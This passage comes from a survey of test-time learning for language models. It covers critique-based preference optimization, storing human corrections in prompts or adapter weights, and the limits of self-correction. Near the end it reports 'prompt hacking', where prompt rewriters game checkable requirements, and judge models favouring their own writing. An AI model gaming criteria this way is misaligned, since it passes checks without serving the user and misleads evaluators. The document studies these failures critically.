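| Starting model after DPO | 23.1 | 32.3 | 50.4 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 34.9 | 36.9 | 59.0 | 66.4 |
| Starting model with TPO | 40.5 | 33.0 | 69.7 | 71.2 |

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use LLM judges, which tend to prefer longer answers. TPO raised the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate by 24 points but the length-adjusted rate by only 5. On the length-adjusted rate, it finished less than a point ahead of DPO and behind Llama 3.1 Instruct. Much of its advantage on AlpacaEval therefore seems to come from length. Length can't explain the gain on MATH-500, where answers are either right or wrong.

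TPO also scored higher than the DPO model on two other benchmarks, for helpfulness and safety. But those scores came from the same reward model that TPO had used to pick the highest-scoring of 15 answers, so TPO would be expected to do well on them.

The DPO model wrote only one answer to each request, so TPO used much more computation. To test whether the critiques helped beyond letting TPO choose among many answers, Li and colleagues compared TPO with generating more answers and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. The critiques evidently did help, since GPT-4 rated TPO's answer better in 65.2% of comparisons with the best of 30 answers and 57.5% with the best of 60.

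The contrast between good and bad answers also helped. In another version, the model criticised only its best answer, without seeing the worst. The reward model's scores still rose for the starting model, but less than with TPO from the second round on. For models with preference training, this version barely raised the scores, while TPO kept raising them.

TPO failed with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct, whose scores fell with each round. Li and colleagues concluded that TPO needs a model that is good at interpreting and following written feedback. Cho and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about TICL after it failed with two smaller models.

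TPO uses its critiques for one request and then discards them. Li and colleagues estimate that TPO needs 9.3 petaFLOPs per request (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ calculations), compared with 72,840 for training the DPO model. They present this as a large saving, which lasts for about the first 7,800 requests. After that, TPO has used more computation than the training did, and a popular service would reach that point very quickly.

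### Combining several good answers

*Textual Self-Attention Network* (Mo, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) extends TPO with a method called TSAN. It argues that different answers may be good in different ways, one clearer and another more accurate, and that revising a single answer wastes the strengths of the others. TSAN takes the four answers that a reward model scores highest and has a language model write an analysis of their strengths and weaknesses. The language model uses the analysis to combine them into a new answer, criticises the result and writes four revisions. The reward model scores everything again, and the best four answers go into the next round. TSAN is named by analogy with attention, the operation by which language models weigh different parts of their input, but it does all of its weighing in ordinary text.

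Mo and colleagues ran TSAN and TPO for five rounds each, using the same starting model and reward model as the TPO paper. TSAN did better on five of seven measures, mostly by small margins. TPO did better on MATH-500, with 32.0% against 28.2%. TSAN beat Llama 3.1 Instruct on only four of the seven measures, although Mo and colleagues write in their abstract that it outperforms that model. Llama 3.1 Instruct did better on the two AlpacaEval win rates and the helpfulness score.

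The baselines in these tests are suspiciously weak. Llama 3.1 Instruct solved 24.0% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 66.4% in the TPO paper. Mo and colleagues ran a compressed version that stores each weight in about four bits, but compression does not seem to explain the whole gap. Mistral Small, which they do not list as compressed, also scored lower than in the TPO paper, at 27.6% compared with 57.6%. Something else in the set-up, such as a limit on answer length or how the program reads the answers, probably lowered the scores, and it may not have affected every method equally.

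Mo and colleagues' tests with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 20B look more reliable, because the model's scores were already high without either method. TSAN raised its Arena-Hard score from 72.5 to 82.8, compared with 75.2 for TPO, and beat TPO on all seven measures. TSAN also improved the reward scores of the small Llama model that had got worse with TPO. Mo and colleagues suggest that a weak model can compare concrete answers more easily than it can act on an abstract critique.

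TSAN can also make answers longer without making them better. With Qwen-3-Plus, a model available only through its developer's servers, TSAN raised the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate from 68.4% to 71.7% but lowered the length-adjusted rate from 65.1% to 57.6%.

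## Human feedback stored in the prompt or in the weights

GEPA and TPO get their feedback from scoring programs and reward models. Corrections from people contain information about their personal standards that no program has. Wang and colleagues had 30 people correct an agent's work on 600 tasks. The researchers stored the lessons from some people as text in the agent's prompt, and the lessons from others as changes to its weights. They call the method test-time adaptation through human-agent interaction (TAHI).

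### Twenty sessions with each person

Fifteen of the people, all doctoral students in computer science, worked on abstracts for research papers, starting from the title and introduction. The other fifteen, who had experience in data analysis, worked on charts. Each person did 20 tasks with an agent running on Qwen3.6-35B, an open model. In each domain, five people used an agent that learned through its prompt, five used one that learned through its weights, and five used one that did not learn.

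The agent starts a session with a plan, a draft and a list of pass-or-fail criteria. The person can send messages, edit the draft directly, change the plan or correct the criteria. The agent then revises its work, and they repeat this until the person is satisfied. Meanwhile, Claude Sonnet 4.6 updates the criteria to reflect the standards that the person's actions imply.

In the prompt version, Claude then reads the record of the person's actions and updates two sets of notes for the agent. The memory holds facts and preferences, such as a liking for simple wording. The skills describe procedures, such as opening an abstract with a sentence of motivation before introducing the method. Claude has instructions to merge duplicates, drop details that apply to only one task and keep the memory about the same length. When the person has edited the draft, the edited version serves as a reference,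 so these notes closely resemble TICL's critiques.

In the weights version, DPO trains an adapter to prefer the final draft to the first. The researchers condense the session into a single attempt, so that the agent learns to produce the final draft without waiting for corrections. As in DITTO, the model also generates new drafts during training, which serve as further rejected examples. Reinforcement learning on the criteria worked less well because the agent rarely scored above 0.4 out of 1, which left it few high-scoring attempts to learn from.

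### Similar gains from both forms

Wang and colleagues measured learning by grading the agent's first draft on each task, written before the person commented on that task. They graded against the final criteria from that session and gave the same tasks to an unadapted agent. They also tested both agents on 30 new tasks, with criteria that Claude wrote from each person's general guidelines and earlier sessions. The table shows the percentage of criteria met.

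| Where the lessons went | Task | Unadapted | Adapted | After the person's corrections | New tasks, unadapted | New tasks, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Abstracts | 81.7 | 85.4 | 89.5 | 90.2 | 93.5 |
| Prompt | Charts | 77.0 | 86.9 | 95.0 | 89.9 | 92.1 |
| Weights | Abstracts | 82.8 | 86.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 | 93.0 |
| Weights | Charts | 69.0 | 81.1 | 93.8 | 86.2 | 91.2 |

All eight gains are statistically significant, although the tests on the original tasks treat each person's 20 tasks as independent. The paper's headline figure is a 20.9% relative improvement on charts with weight updates, but the scores in its table rise from 69.0 to 81.1, which is 17.5%. The other three relative gains it reports on the original tasks match the table.

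Weight updates gained 12.1 points on charts and the notes gained 9.9, but the weights group started lower. On charts, the notes closed 55% of the gap between the unadapted draft and the corrected version, and the weight updates closed 49%. On abstracts, the shares were 47% and 45%. Weight updates did better on the new tasks, removing 42% of the failures on abstracts and 36% on charts, compared with 34% and 22% for the notes. This could mean that training generalizes better, but each figure comes from only five people.

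The two groups also applied different standards. On the 20 chart tasks, the same kind of unadapted agent scored 77.0 by the first group's criteria, 69.0 by the second group's, and 66.4 by the criteria of the people whose agent did not learn. That spread is about as large as the gains. The criteria also came from sessions that began with the adapted agent's draft, so they may favour features of that draft or concentrate on its remaining faults, and any bias could go in either direction.

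The prompt version also had help from a stronger model, Claude, which wrote the notes because the open models that Wang and colleagues tried could not write reusable ones. The results therefore don't show that Qwen could have learned from its own notes. In the weights version, Qwen trained directly on the corrected outputs. No group had an agent that used both the notes and the trained weights.

### What the corrections contained

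Only a small part of what the agent learned came from people's messages. Wang and colleagues took the sessions in which the agent had not adapted and compared notes based on messages alone with notes based on everything the person did.

| Source of the notes | Abstracts | Charts |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 80.8 | 66.4 |
| Messages only | 81.9 | 68.0 |
| All actions | 84.9 | 75.6 |

Messages alone added 1.1 and 1.6 points, while all actions together added 4.1 and 9.2. People can move a label on a chart more easily than they can explain where it should go, and a model can then describe the change. This fits Shaikh and colleagues' finding that people's own written instructions captured their style badly. But besides direct edits, the full set of actions included people's corrections to the criteria, and notes based on those corrections may closely resemble the later grading criteria.

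The sessions revealed standards that Claude had missed. When Claude wrote criteria from the task instructions alone, the agent's first drafts met 98.3% of them on abstracts and 88.7% on charts. The first drafts met only 82.3% and 66.4% of the criteria that developed during the sessions.

The agents learned some kinds of expertise much more easily than others. For the criteria that the unadapted agent failed, Wang and colleagues compared how many the adapted agent met with how many still needed the person's corrections. On abstracts, the agents picked up 70% to 74% of the expertise about terminology and surface form, such as word limits and punctuation, but 42% to 43% of the expertise about framing the problem and choosing the right level of detail. On charts, they met 94.4% of the requirements about valid web pages, but missed 60.1% and 50.0% of the expertise about colour and emphasis under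 the two methods.

The notes and the weight updates captured much the same things. This is surprising, since training can in principle pick up habits that nobody has put into words. But the test could hardly have detected such habits, because every criterion was a written sentence. A chart that looked more like the person's own work would score no higher unless a criterion described the resemblance.

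About 70% of each person's criteria also appeared in most other people's lists for the same task. The agents improved by 0.3 to 8.8 points on these shared criteria and by 6.2 to 19.6 points on the personal ones. Combining lessons from several people worked less well. On abstracts, merging everyone's notes lowered the overall score by 2.7 points and training one model on everyone's sessions lowered it by 2.3, while averaging the separate adapters raised it by 1 point. On charts, all three methods raised the score, by 1.1 to 3.3 points.

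The clearest difference was in the number of input tokens. On abstracts, the agent with trained weights read 62.6% fewer than the agent with notes, and on charts it read 88.3% fewer. The notes also made the agent's outputs longer than the unadapted agent's, by 20.1% on abstracts and 6.1% on charts, mainly because its messages to the user more than doubled in length. Training the weights made outputs 9.1% shorter on abstracts and 4.4% shorter on charts.

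*ProTTT* (2026) reports a similar saving from storing information about users in parameters. Its method cut the average prompt from 18,900 tokens to 748 and the response time per query from 273.5 to 26.2 milliseconds, after 2.8 seconds of processing for each user. On another benchmark, methods that looked up passages from the user's history gave better results.

### When the best option needs new weights

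A system that can change only its prompt may choose prompts very well and still fail more often than one that can also change its weights. *Where Should Learning Live?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) separates failures caused by poor choices from failures caused by being unable to change the weights. In the paper, a system picks a prompt and a set of weights for each task from options that developers prepared in advance. Its regret is the number of extra failures compared with using the best single pair from the beginning.

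Suppose there are two prompts and one adapter, and each pair would fail this many times in 100 tasks:

| | Original weights | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 34 | 30 |
| Instructions with examples | 36 | 25 |

The best pair fails 25 times. A system restricted to the original weights soon settles on the short instructions and fails 35 times, for a regret of 10. Nine of those extra failures come from the restriction, since the best prompt available fails 34 times, and one comes from the system's choices. A system with all four pairs has more to try out and fails 29 times. All four of its extra failures come from its choices, but its regret is still lower because it has no restriction.

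The example also shows the risk of choosing the instructions and the weights one after the other. With the original weights, the short instructions look better. A developer who settles on them and then adds the adapter ends up with 30 failures and never finds the pair with 25. Kim and colleagues prove that the loss can be much worse when each change alone does harm and only the two together help. In their example, a selector updates the prompt and the weights in turn, at a fixed learning rate, and its total loss grows in proportion to the number of tasks. The total loss of a selector that considers prompt and weights as pairs stays below a fixed limit.

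A third term covers the effects of earlier choices. A coding agent that changes its prompt halfway through a project inherits code written under the old prompt, which may help or hurt. The full decomposition is

$$L - V_{\text{all}} = (\tilde{L} - V_{\text{allowed}}) + (V_{\text{allowed}} - V_{\text{all}}) + (L - \tilde{L})$$

L is the actual number of failures. L̃ is the number there would have been if each choice had faced the history that using it from the start would have produced. V_allowed is the number for the best single option the system may use, and V_all is the number for the best of all the pairs. The terms on the right measure selection, restriction and history.

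Adding tasks reduces the average loss from selection but not from a restriction. Kim and colleagues give √(T log K / 2) as an upper limit on the total selection loss, where T is the number of tasks and K the number of options, for a standard selection algorithm that receives feedback on how every option would have done. With a hundred times as many tasks, this limit grows only tenfold, whereas the total loss from a restriction can grow a hundredfold.

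The test used Spider, a benchmark in which a model turns questions about databases into SQL queries. Qwen3.5-9B answered 1,034 questions with each of six prompts, using the original weights and then each of three adapters. Each adapter was trained three times, and the results were averaged. The best combination of prompt and weights failed on an average of 299.7 questions.

| Options | Number of options | Expected failures | Regret |
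|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 6 | 359.9 | 60.2 |
| Weights only | 4 | 319.4 | 19.7 |
| All pairs | 24 | 315.0 | 15.4 |

Restricting the system to prompts accounted for 51.3 of the 60.2 extra failures, and poor selection accounted for the other 8.9. Most of the improvement came from having an adapter, and choosing prompts as well added only a small, uncertain gain. When Kim and colleagues limited each system to four options, the weights-only and all-pairs systems did about equally well.

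A real case like the example above also occurred on Spider. With the original weights, a prompt with two worked examples scored lower than direct instructions, 63.7% to 66.1%. With one of the adapters, the same prompt scored higher, 70.2% to 69.3%.

These systems received the results that all their options would have produced on each question, which normally aren't available to a deployed system. When the system with all 24 pairs received only the result of the pair it had used, its regret rose to 24.3. Picking one pair at random and keeping it gave a regret of 26.6, so learning from ordinary feedback helped very little over about a thousand questions.

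The experiment illustrates the decomposition reasonably well, but it is a weak test of prompts against training. Each adapter learned from 11,752 questions with correct answers, while the prompts contained general instructions and at most two examples. None of the prompts came from critiques of failed attempts. A method such as GEPA might have found a better prompt and reduced the loss caused by the restriction.

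History had little effect in a second experiment, on conversations about databases. One selector changed its prompt or weights on almost all of the 1,203 turns and another did so only about 12 times, but their failure counts differed by 2.4 out of roughly 490, which could be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues also work out when an adapter repays its cost. Suppose an adapter costs $2 more to prepare than a prompt and saves one cent per request. It pays for itself after 200 requests, provided both options are good enough for the job. If the model or the task changes before then, the developer may have to prepare a new adapter.

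### Adapters and prompts for writing style

TICL beat DITTO in a comparison that gave TICL much stronger models. Two comparisons from 2026 used the same model for prompting and training, and training did better on writing style in both, though these results come with reservations.

*Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) trained an adapter for each of 50 fiction writers and compared it with a prompt containing five passages retrieved from the writer's earlier texts. It measured the probability the model gave to the writer's real continuation of a story. With Qwen3-4B, the adapter made each token about 1.6 times as probable as it was without any of the writer's texts, while the retrieved passages made it only 1.06 times as probable. The adapter did better for all 50 writers. However, this measure favours adapters, because training directly optimizes this kind of probability.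 An LLM judge preferred the adapter's outputs in only 59.8% of 750 comparisons, and a judge from another company preferred them in 45.9%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the adapter's advantage in probability disappeared.

The adapters also invented facts. Some of Deng's questions about 50 fictional users concerned things the users had never mentioned, such as a peanut allergy. The adapter correctly denied these in 8.7% of cases, and in 53.3% when the prompt told it to say if a subject had not come up. Retrieval with a similar instruction reached 99.0%. But retrieval also denied too much, recalling only 35.3% of the facts that users had mentioned, compared with 70.7% for the adapter with the instruction. For someone who wants help with emails, the adapter's mistakes are probably worse, because an invented detail may be sent unnoticed, while a missing one is easy to add.

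Deng also tested the adapters on real product reviews, where they predicted users' star ratings correctly 31.5% of the time, compared with 59.5% for always giving the most common rating. Forcing the model to output a single digit from 1 to 5 raised accuracy to 100%. Deng concludes that the adapters had scored poorly only because they had stopped following the format, but perfect prediction of star ratings is implausible, so the test may be flawed.

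The second comparison adds a method that changes neither the prompt nor the weights. Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Weightless Fine-Tuning*, adjust the model's logits, the raw scores from which it calculates the probability of each possible next token. The method works in three steps:

1. Run the model over the user's texts and record, at each position, the difference between the model's prediction and what the user wrote.
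2. Estimate how correcting that difference by training would have changed the model's prediction for the new task. To do this, run the model ten times on both texts with random parts of it switched off, and measure how the two sets of logits vary together.
3. Add the estimated changes to the logits for the new task and generate the text as usual.

The tests asked for paper titles, news headlines and paraphrased tweets in a given author's style. ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an output shares with the author's real text, gave these averages on a scale from 0 to 1:

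| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five of the author's texts in the prompt | 0.271 | 0.198 |
| Fine-tuning for each author | 0.321 | 0.259 |
| Adjusted logits | 0.335 | 0.287 |

Fine-tuning beat prompting on both models, and adjusting the logits did at least as well with less than 7% of the computation. But for paper titles, fine-tuning used 50 examples per author and the prompt used only five. A score based on shared words also rises when a model guesses a headline's topic, not just when it matches the style. On style, two annotators preferred outputs from the adjusted logits to those from fine-tuning in an average of 31 of 50 comparisons, which could be chance. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their method with a prompt that contained critiques.

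A trained adapter does not always learn much personal style. In *Small Is Enough*, Chakravorty (2026) trained adapters on 414 paragraphs from one researcher's papers to rewrite machine-edited text in that person's style. A classifier gave the rewritten paragraphs a probability of only 0.51 to 0.53 of being the researcher's own writing. Five LLM judges found the rewrites less machine-like than the edited versions, so the adapters had mostly learned to remove signs of machine editing. The study did not compare the adapters with a prompted model.

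Training on a person's texts is difficult partly because the model learns their subjects along with their style. TICL addresses this by telling the critic to leave out content. *EDITORS Know Your Style!* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach that works on the model's internal activations. A language model first restates each text in neutral prose, which keeps the content and removes most of the style. An adapter trained on these restatements is used to find the directions in the activations that mainly carry content. The method removes those directions while training a second adapter on the original texts. The paper reports closer imitation of style and less copying from the training texts.

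Whether the extra quality matters also depends on the reader. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study, experts preferred the models' texts to the human writers' only after fine-tuning, but 131 ordinary readers already preferred the prompted models' texts.

### Reading, correcting and deleting what the model learned

A user can find and delete a mistaken note, but nobody can find a mistake by reading an adapter's weights. The table compares notes and adapters with adjusted logits.

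| | Notes in the prompt | Adapter | Adjusted logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Open the file | Infer it from the model's outputs | Read the user's texts, but not the corrections |
| Correct | Edit the line | Train again | Change the texts |
| Delete | Remove the line and any copies | Retrain without the example, or discard the adapter | Leave the text out |
| Move to a new model | Copy the notes and test them | Train a new adapter | Recalculate |

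In Deng's experiments, setting the adapter's changes to zero in one group of layers raised the rate at which the model correctly denied things users had never mentioned by 33 percentage points. It also lowered the recall of real facts by 20 points, because the same weights affected both.

Retraining without one example is possible, but it is harder in TAHI because the agent trains after every session and uses the updated weights in the next. To remove the third session, a developer would have to repeat the training for the other 17. Even then, people gave their later corrections in response to drafts that the third session had influenced. Discarding the adapter is simple and certain to remove the session's effect, but it also removes everything else the agent learned from that person. With adjusted logits, the correction is a sum over the user's texts, so leaving one out should remove only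 its effect.

Text can also be hard to delete. In TAHI, Claude rewrites the notes after each session, so the same correction may end up in both the memory and a skill, worded differently. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) argues that deletion must still work after a system has turned a memory into a skill or trained it into parameters. Some products also keep notes that users can't see. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial agents, distinguishes visible memory from internal memory, which may stay hidden, and from information that an agent recalls from old conversations. A user may therefore have to delete old chats as well as the entry in the memory list.

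*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators require memory that users can inspect and edit, partly so that users can correct wrong inferences. It also proposes that companies not put the controls deep in a settings menu. Access alone may not be enough. According to *What should AI forget?* (2026), users often have an incomplete idea of what a system remembers and how this affects its behaviour.

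For *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 software developers who keep files of written instructions for coding agents. As the files grew, most rarely read them in full and could not tell which rules the agent was following. Users can read a note to see what the system stored, but not whether the note affects the output. In Zhao and colleagues' study, for example, agents often did equally well when symbols replaced their lessons.

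The MemoSync researchers then built a tool in which the agent proposes each new memory and reports which ones it is using. The developer can approve or edit a memory and limit it to one project. In a study with 132 people, those using the tool did significantly better on programming tasks than those using automatic memory or an ordinary instruction file. The tool's users also checked and changed the memory far more often, but did not report a heavier workload. An exploratory analysis found that the tool brought the agent's memory closer to what people expected mainly by helping them see more accurately what the agent remembered.

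Notes are also easier to keep when the user changes models. *Don't Start Over* (2026) points out that trained personal parameters work with only one base model and need costly retraining when it changes. A preference such as "no gridlines" should apply to any model, unlike a TICL critique of one model's faults. The user could therefore keep the notes about their own preferences and drop those about the old model's habits, which they couldn't do with an adapter.

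## Errors when a model judges its own work without a reference

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, people corrected the agent whenever its work did not meet their standards. Often a model has no person, test or reference to rely on and must judge for itself whether a draft needs changing. It may then keep a bad answer or replace a good one.

Suppose a model answers a share a of questions correctly and then reviews every answer. Let r be the probability that the review repairs a wrong answer, and h the probability that it spoils a right one. The change in accuracy is

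$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

so revision helps only if (1 − a)r is greater than ah. Take a = 0.8, r = 0.15 and h = 0.05. Out of 100 answers, the model repairs 3 of the 20 wrong ones and spoils 4 of the 80 right ones, and accuracy falls to 79%. The model is three times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but it has four times as many right answers to spoil. If it started at 95% accuracy, r would have to be more than 19 times h.

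Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, applied this formula to 29 open-weight models. They answered yes-or-no reading questions, school arithmetic problems and questions about causes, then reconsidered their answers without any new information. Accuracy fell in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test. Two of the cases show how much the starting point matters:

| | Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | Llama 3.1 70B, reading questions |
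|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Wrong answers repaired | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Right answers spoiled | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The larger model was much more careful with its right answers and still lost accuracy, because it had so many of them.

The smaller model's gain is not very impressive. Llama 3.1 8B can solve most school arithmetic problems when it writes out its reasoning, so a first score of 17.4% suggests that something in the set-up lowered its score. The second attempt may have made up for a bad first prompt without the model identifying any particular mistake.

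### Hidden answers and weak first prompts

Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023) raised scores by about 20 points on average, but by at most 0.2 points in mathematics. ChatGPT's feedback on its own math solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, so the revision step usually had no reported error to fix. When an outside source identified which answers were wrong, the gain rose above 5 points.

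Later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that some reported gains in reasoning also came from outside help. Earlier experiments had used the correct answer to decide when to stop, so the model revised only wrong answers. This sets h to zero, which means revision could not lower accuracy. Huang and colleagues tested revision with and without this stopping rule.

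| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping when right | After two unaided rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school arithmetic | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school arithmetic | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per test, so its 2-point gain in arithmetic amounts to four questions and its 6.5-point loss to thirteen. GPT-3.5 answered the full sets, and its drop in accuracy on common-sense questions is far too large to be chance. That test is multiple choice, and the wrong options often look relevant. Huang and colleagues think being asked to review its answer pushed the model towards a different option. They tried three wordings of the request on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, and none raised accuracy.

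Some of the other gains came from weak first prompts. One of Self-Refine's tasks was to write text that includes 20 to 30 given concepts, and the feedback prompt explained this task more fully than the first prompt did. Huang and colleagues found that the feedback loop, which used seven calls to the model, raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1 with the original prompts. When they put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and running the loop lowered the score to 75.1.

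"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" tested whether criticism was a good use of extra computation. Three copies of ChatGPT debated arithmetic problems for two rounds, producing nine answers per problem, and reached 83.0% accuracy. Taking the most common of nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

Kamoi and colleagues found similar problems across the field. In some of Self-Refine's tasks, the first prompt had examples that were mislabelled or did not match the task, while the revision prompts had correct ones. Tests of Constitutional AI's revisions started from answers the model had written without being told to avoid harmful content. Kamoi and colleagues did accept that self-correction can work when checking is much easier than answering. If a model lists politicians born in New York, for example, it can check the names one at a time. In the Game of 24, where players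 combine four numbers to make 24, it only has to redo the arithmetic.

### Results with newer models

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer models on tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are not. Satisfiability puzzles were the easiest to check. In these puzzles, the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula is true. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires putting the values into the formula.

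All the models improved on these puzzles. Mistral Large's score rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5's from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. For each model, at most 2.1% of all answers went from right to wrong. On other reasoning tests, that figure reached 13.25%.

The result was very different on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions rose from 34.2% to 35.4%, which was not a significant change. The published counts imply that it corrected 16% of its wrong answers and changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones. It avoided a loss only because it started with so few right answers. At the same rates, a starting accuracy of 80% would have fallen by about 19 points.

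Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate how easily a solver could check its answers on each kind of task in a varied reasoning benchmark. Gains from revision tended to be larger on the more checkable tasks, with a correlation of 0.65. Revision tended to make no difference or do harm on tasks that were neither checkable nor heavy on reasoning, such as recommending a film. It improved the average result across all the models on every benchmark. But the researchers did not compare revision with a majority vote or any other use of the extra computation, so Huang and colleagues' objection about that computation still applies.

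Reasoning models, which write out and often re-examine their working before they answer, may have less to gain from a separate review. Stav and colleagues suggest this and high starting scores as reasons the Gemini Pro models improved only slightly. Zhang's results are mixed. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 gained 6.5 points in arithmetic. Phi-4-reasoning-plus started at 92.5% on the same test, then corrected 27 wrong answers but made 31 correct ones wrong. About half of its first attempts reached the length limit before the reasoning was complete, so its result might be different with a higher limit.

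A system could try to predict whether revising an answer will help or hurt. Zhang trained small classifiers to decide whether to ask for a revision, using signals from the first answer such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5 7B on the reading questions, always revising lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while following the classifier raised it to 86.0%. But for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on the questions about causes, always revising raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while following the classifier left it at 56.1%. Training the classifiers also requires questions with known answers. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm that every classifier was tested on questions it hadn't been trained on.

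*AhaPro* (2026) still described self-correction without outside feedback as unreliable in November 2026. Stav and colleagues' results support the narrower claim that a second look is worthwhile when the question itself contains something the model can check its answer against. Neither they nor Zhang tested the strongest models available in late 2026, which may review their work better but also start with more right answers that a review could make wrong.

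### Missed errors and needless changes

When ChatGPT approved 94% of its mathematical solutions, the main problem was that it did not notice its errors. Zhang cites Tyen and colleagues (2024), who found that language models are poor at locating mistakes in reasoning but can correct them when told where they are. A model can also fail later. *AhaPro* distinguishes a model that cannot think of a better answer from one that finds a better answer but does not adopt it. The second failure resembles one that Jiang and colleagues found, in which models did not use clear and accurate feedback.

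Kamoi and colleagues concluded that writing reliable feedback is harder than using it, but an experiment in *PrefPO* suggests the opposite. One model compares the outputs of two prompts against written criteria and explains which is better. Another model then uses the explanation to rewrite the losing prompt. GPT-4o first filled both roles. Replacing it with the stronger GPT-5 as the rewriter improved performance by 11.5%, while replacing it as the critic improved performance by 6.1%. The task was to make a model obey explicit requirements such as word limits, and a critic can easily spot a broken word limit. When the fault is a subtle mistake in a proof, finding it is probably the harder part.

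Models also change answers that were fine. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. When Stav and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to reconsider its clues, it replaced them in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. The game does not explain the loss, because the other models improved at least slightly.

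The wording of the request affects how often this happens. Zhang took 11 models' first answers to the reading questions and asked for a review in five ways, ranging from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to switch. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral request least. The extra changes that came from pressing the models to switch spoiled more answers than they corrected.

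A second round of self-review does not reliably recover the accuracy lost in the first. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's accuracy in arithmetic fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 43.5% and then 36.5%. GPT-4 Turbo fell from 91.5% to 88.0%, then rose to 90.0%.

### Favouritism and gaming

When judging text, a model may also prefer its own because it wrote it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models recognise and favour their own writing. Patel, Kini and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation*, cite this as a reason for caution about their judge, GPT-5.4-nano, which was also one of the three models it scored. The judge compared each text with what the user had actually written. The table shows its style scores, from 1 to 5, for product reviews the models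 wrote without seeing the user's earlier reviews, along with ROUGE-1, which measures shared words.

| Writer of the reviews | Style score from GPT-5.4-nano | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 2.15 | 0.249 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.00 | 0.291 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 1.80 | 0.311 |

The judge ranked the models in the opposite order to the word counts and put itself first. Favouritism could explain this, but at least part of the pattern may have arisen because the GPT model formatted its reviews more like the users did. In the detailed scores, its lead over DeepSeek comes entirely from formatting, and DeepSeek scored slightly higher on word choice, syntax, tone and flow. Patel and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing methods only within one model's outputs.

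When a model revises its work to satisfy written criteria, it can meet them in unwanted ways. *PrefPO* calls this prompt hacking. The test used 148 prompts with requirements that a program can check, chosen because GPT-4o sometimes failed them. PrefPO and TextGrad, an older method that also uses a model's critiques, rewrote the prompts to make GPT-4o comply more reliably. One original prompt asked for at least 50 sentences, and TextGrad's version asked for exactly 65. Another rewritten prompt set a 150-word limit when the original requirement was under 200 words. These changes make a pass more likely, but they rule out answers that the user would have accepted.

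| | Prompts flagged for hacking | Prompts that passed all 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 86% | 84.5% |
| PrefPO | 37% | 82.4% |
| PrefPO, told to make minimal changes | 31% | 75.7% |

The percentages in the middle column come from an LLM judge that also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, so they are more reliable as a comparison between methods than as absolute rates. A short instruction to change as little as possible reduced the hacking slightly but lowered reliability by nearly 7 points.

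Sixteen people with experience of prompting rated a sample of the rewritten prompts for readability, specification and ease of maintenance. TextGrad's prompts scored 2.60 out of 6 and PrefPO's scored 3.53, although TextGrad's pass rate was slightly higher. The raters agreed very little with each other, and they judged the prompts, not the texts that GPT-4o wrote from them, so the study is only weak evidence that people's opinions diverge from measured success.

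Two automatic measures also moved in opposite directions under Patel and colleagues' own method. A model first writes a profile of the user's style under 28 headings, with quotations from four of the user's texts as evidence. It drafts a new text from the four samples, then revises it twice using the profile. Between the revisions, it scores its own work on five features of style and tries to improve the features that scored lowest. For DeepSeek's abstracts of research papers, the two revisions raised the judge's style score from 3.40 to 3.49, but ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, fell from 0.273 to 0.264.

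The model scored itself on the same five features that the judge used, so part of the rise could come from writing to the judge's criteria. The same concern applies to TICL. Patel and colleagues suggest instead that DeepSeek's revisions dropped wording that also appeared in the user's real abstract and added patterns from the profile, which came from other abstracts.

### Past texts as a partial reference

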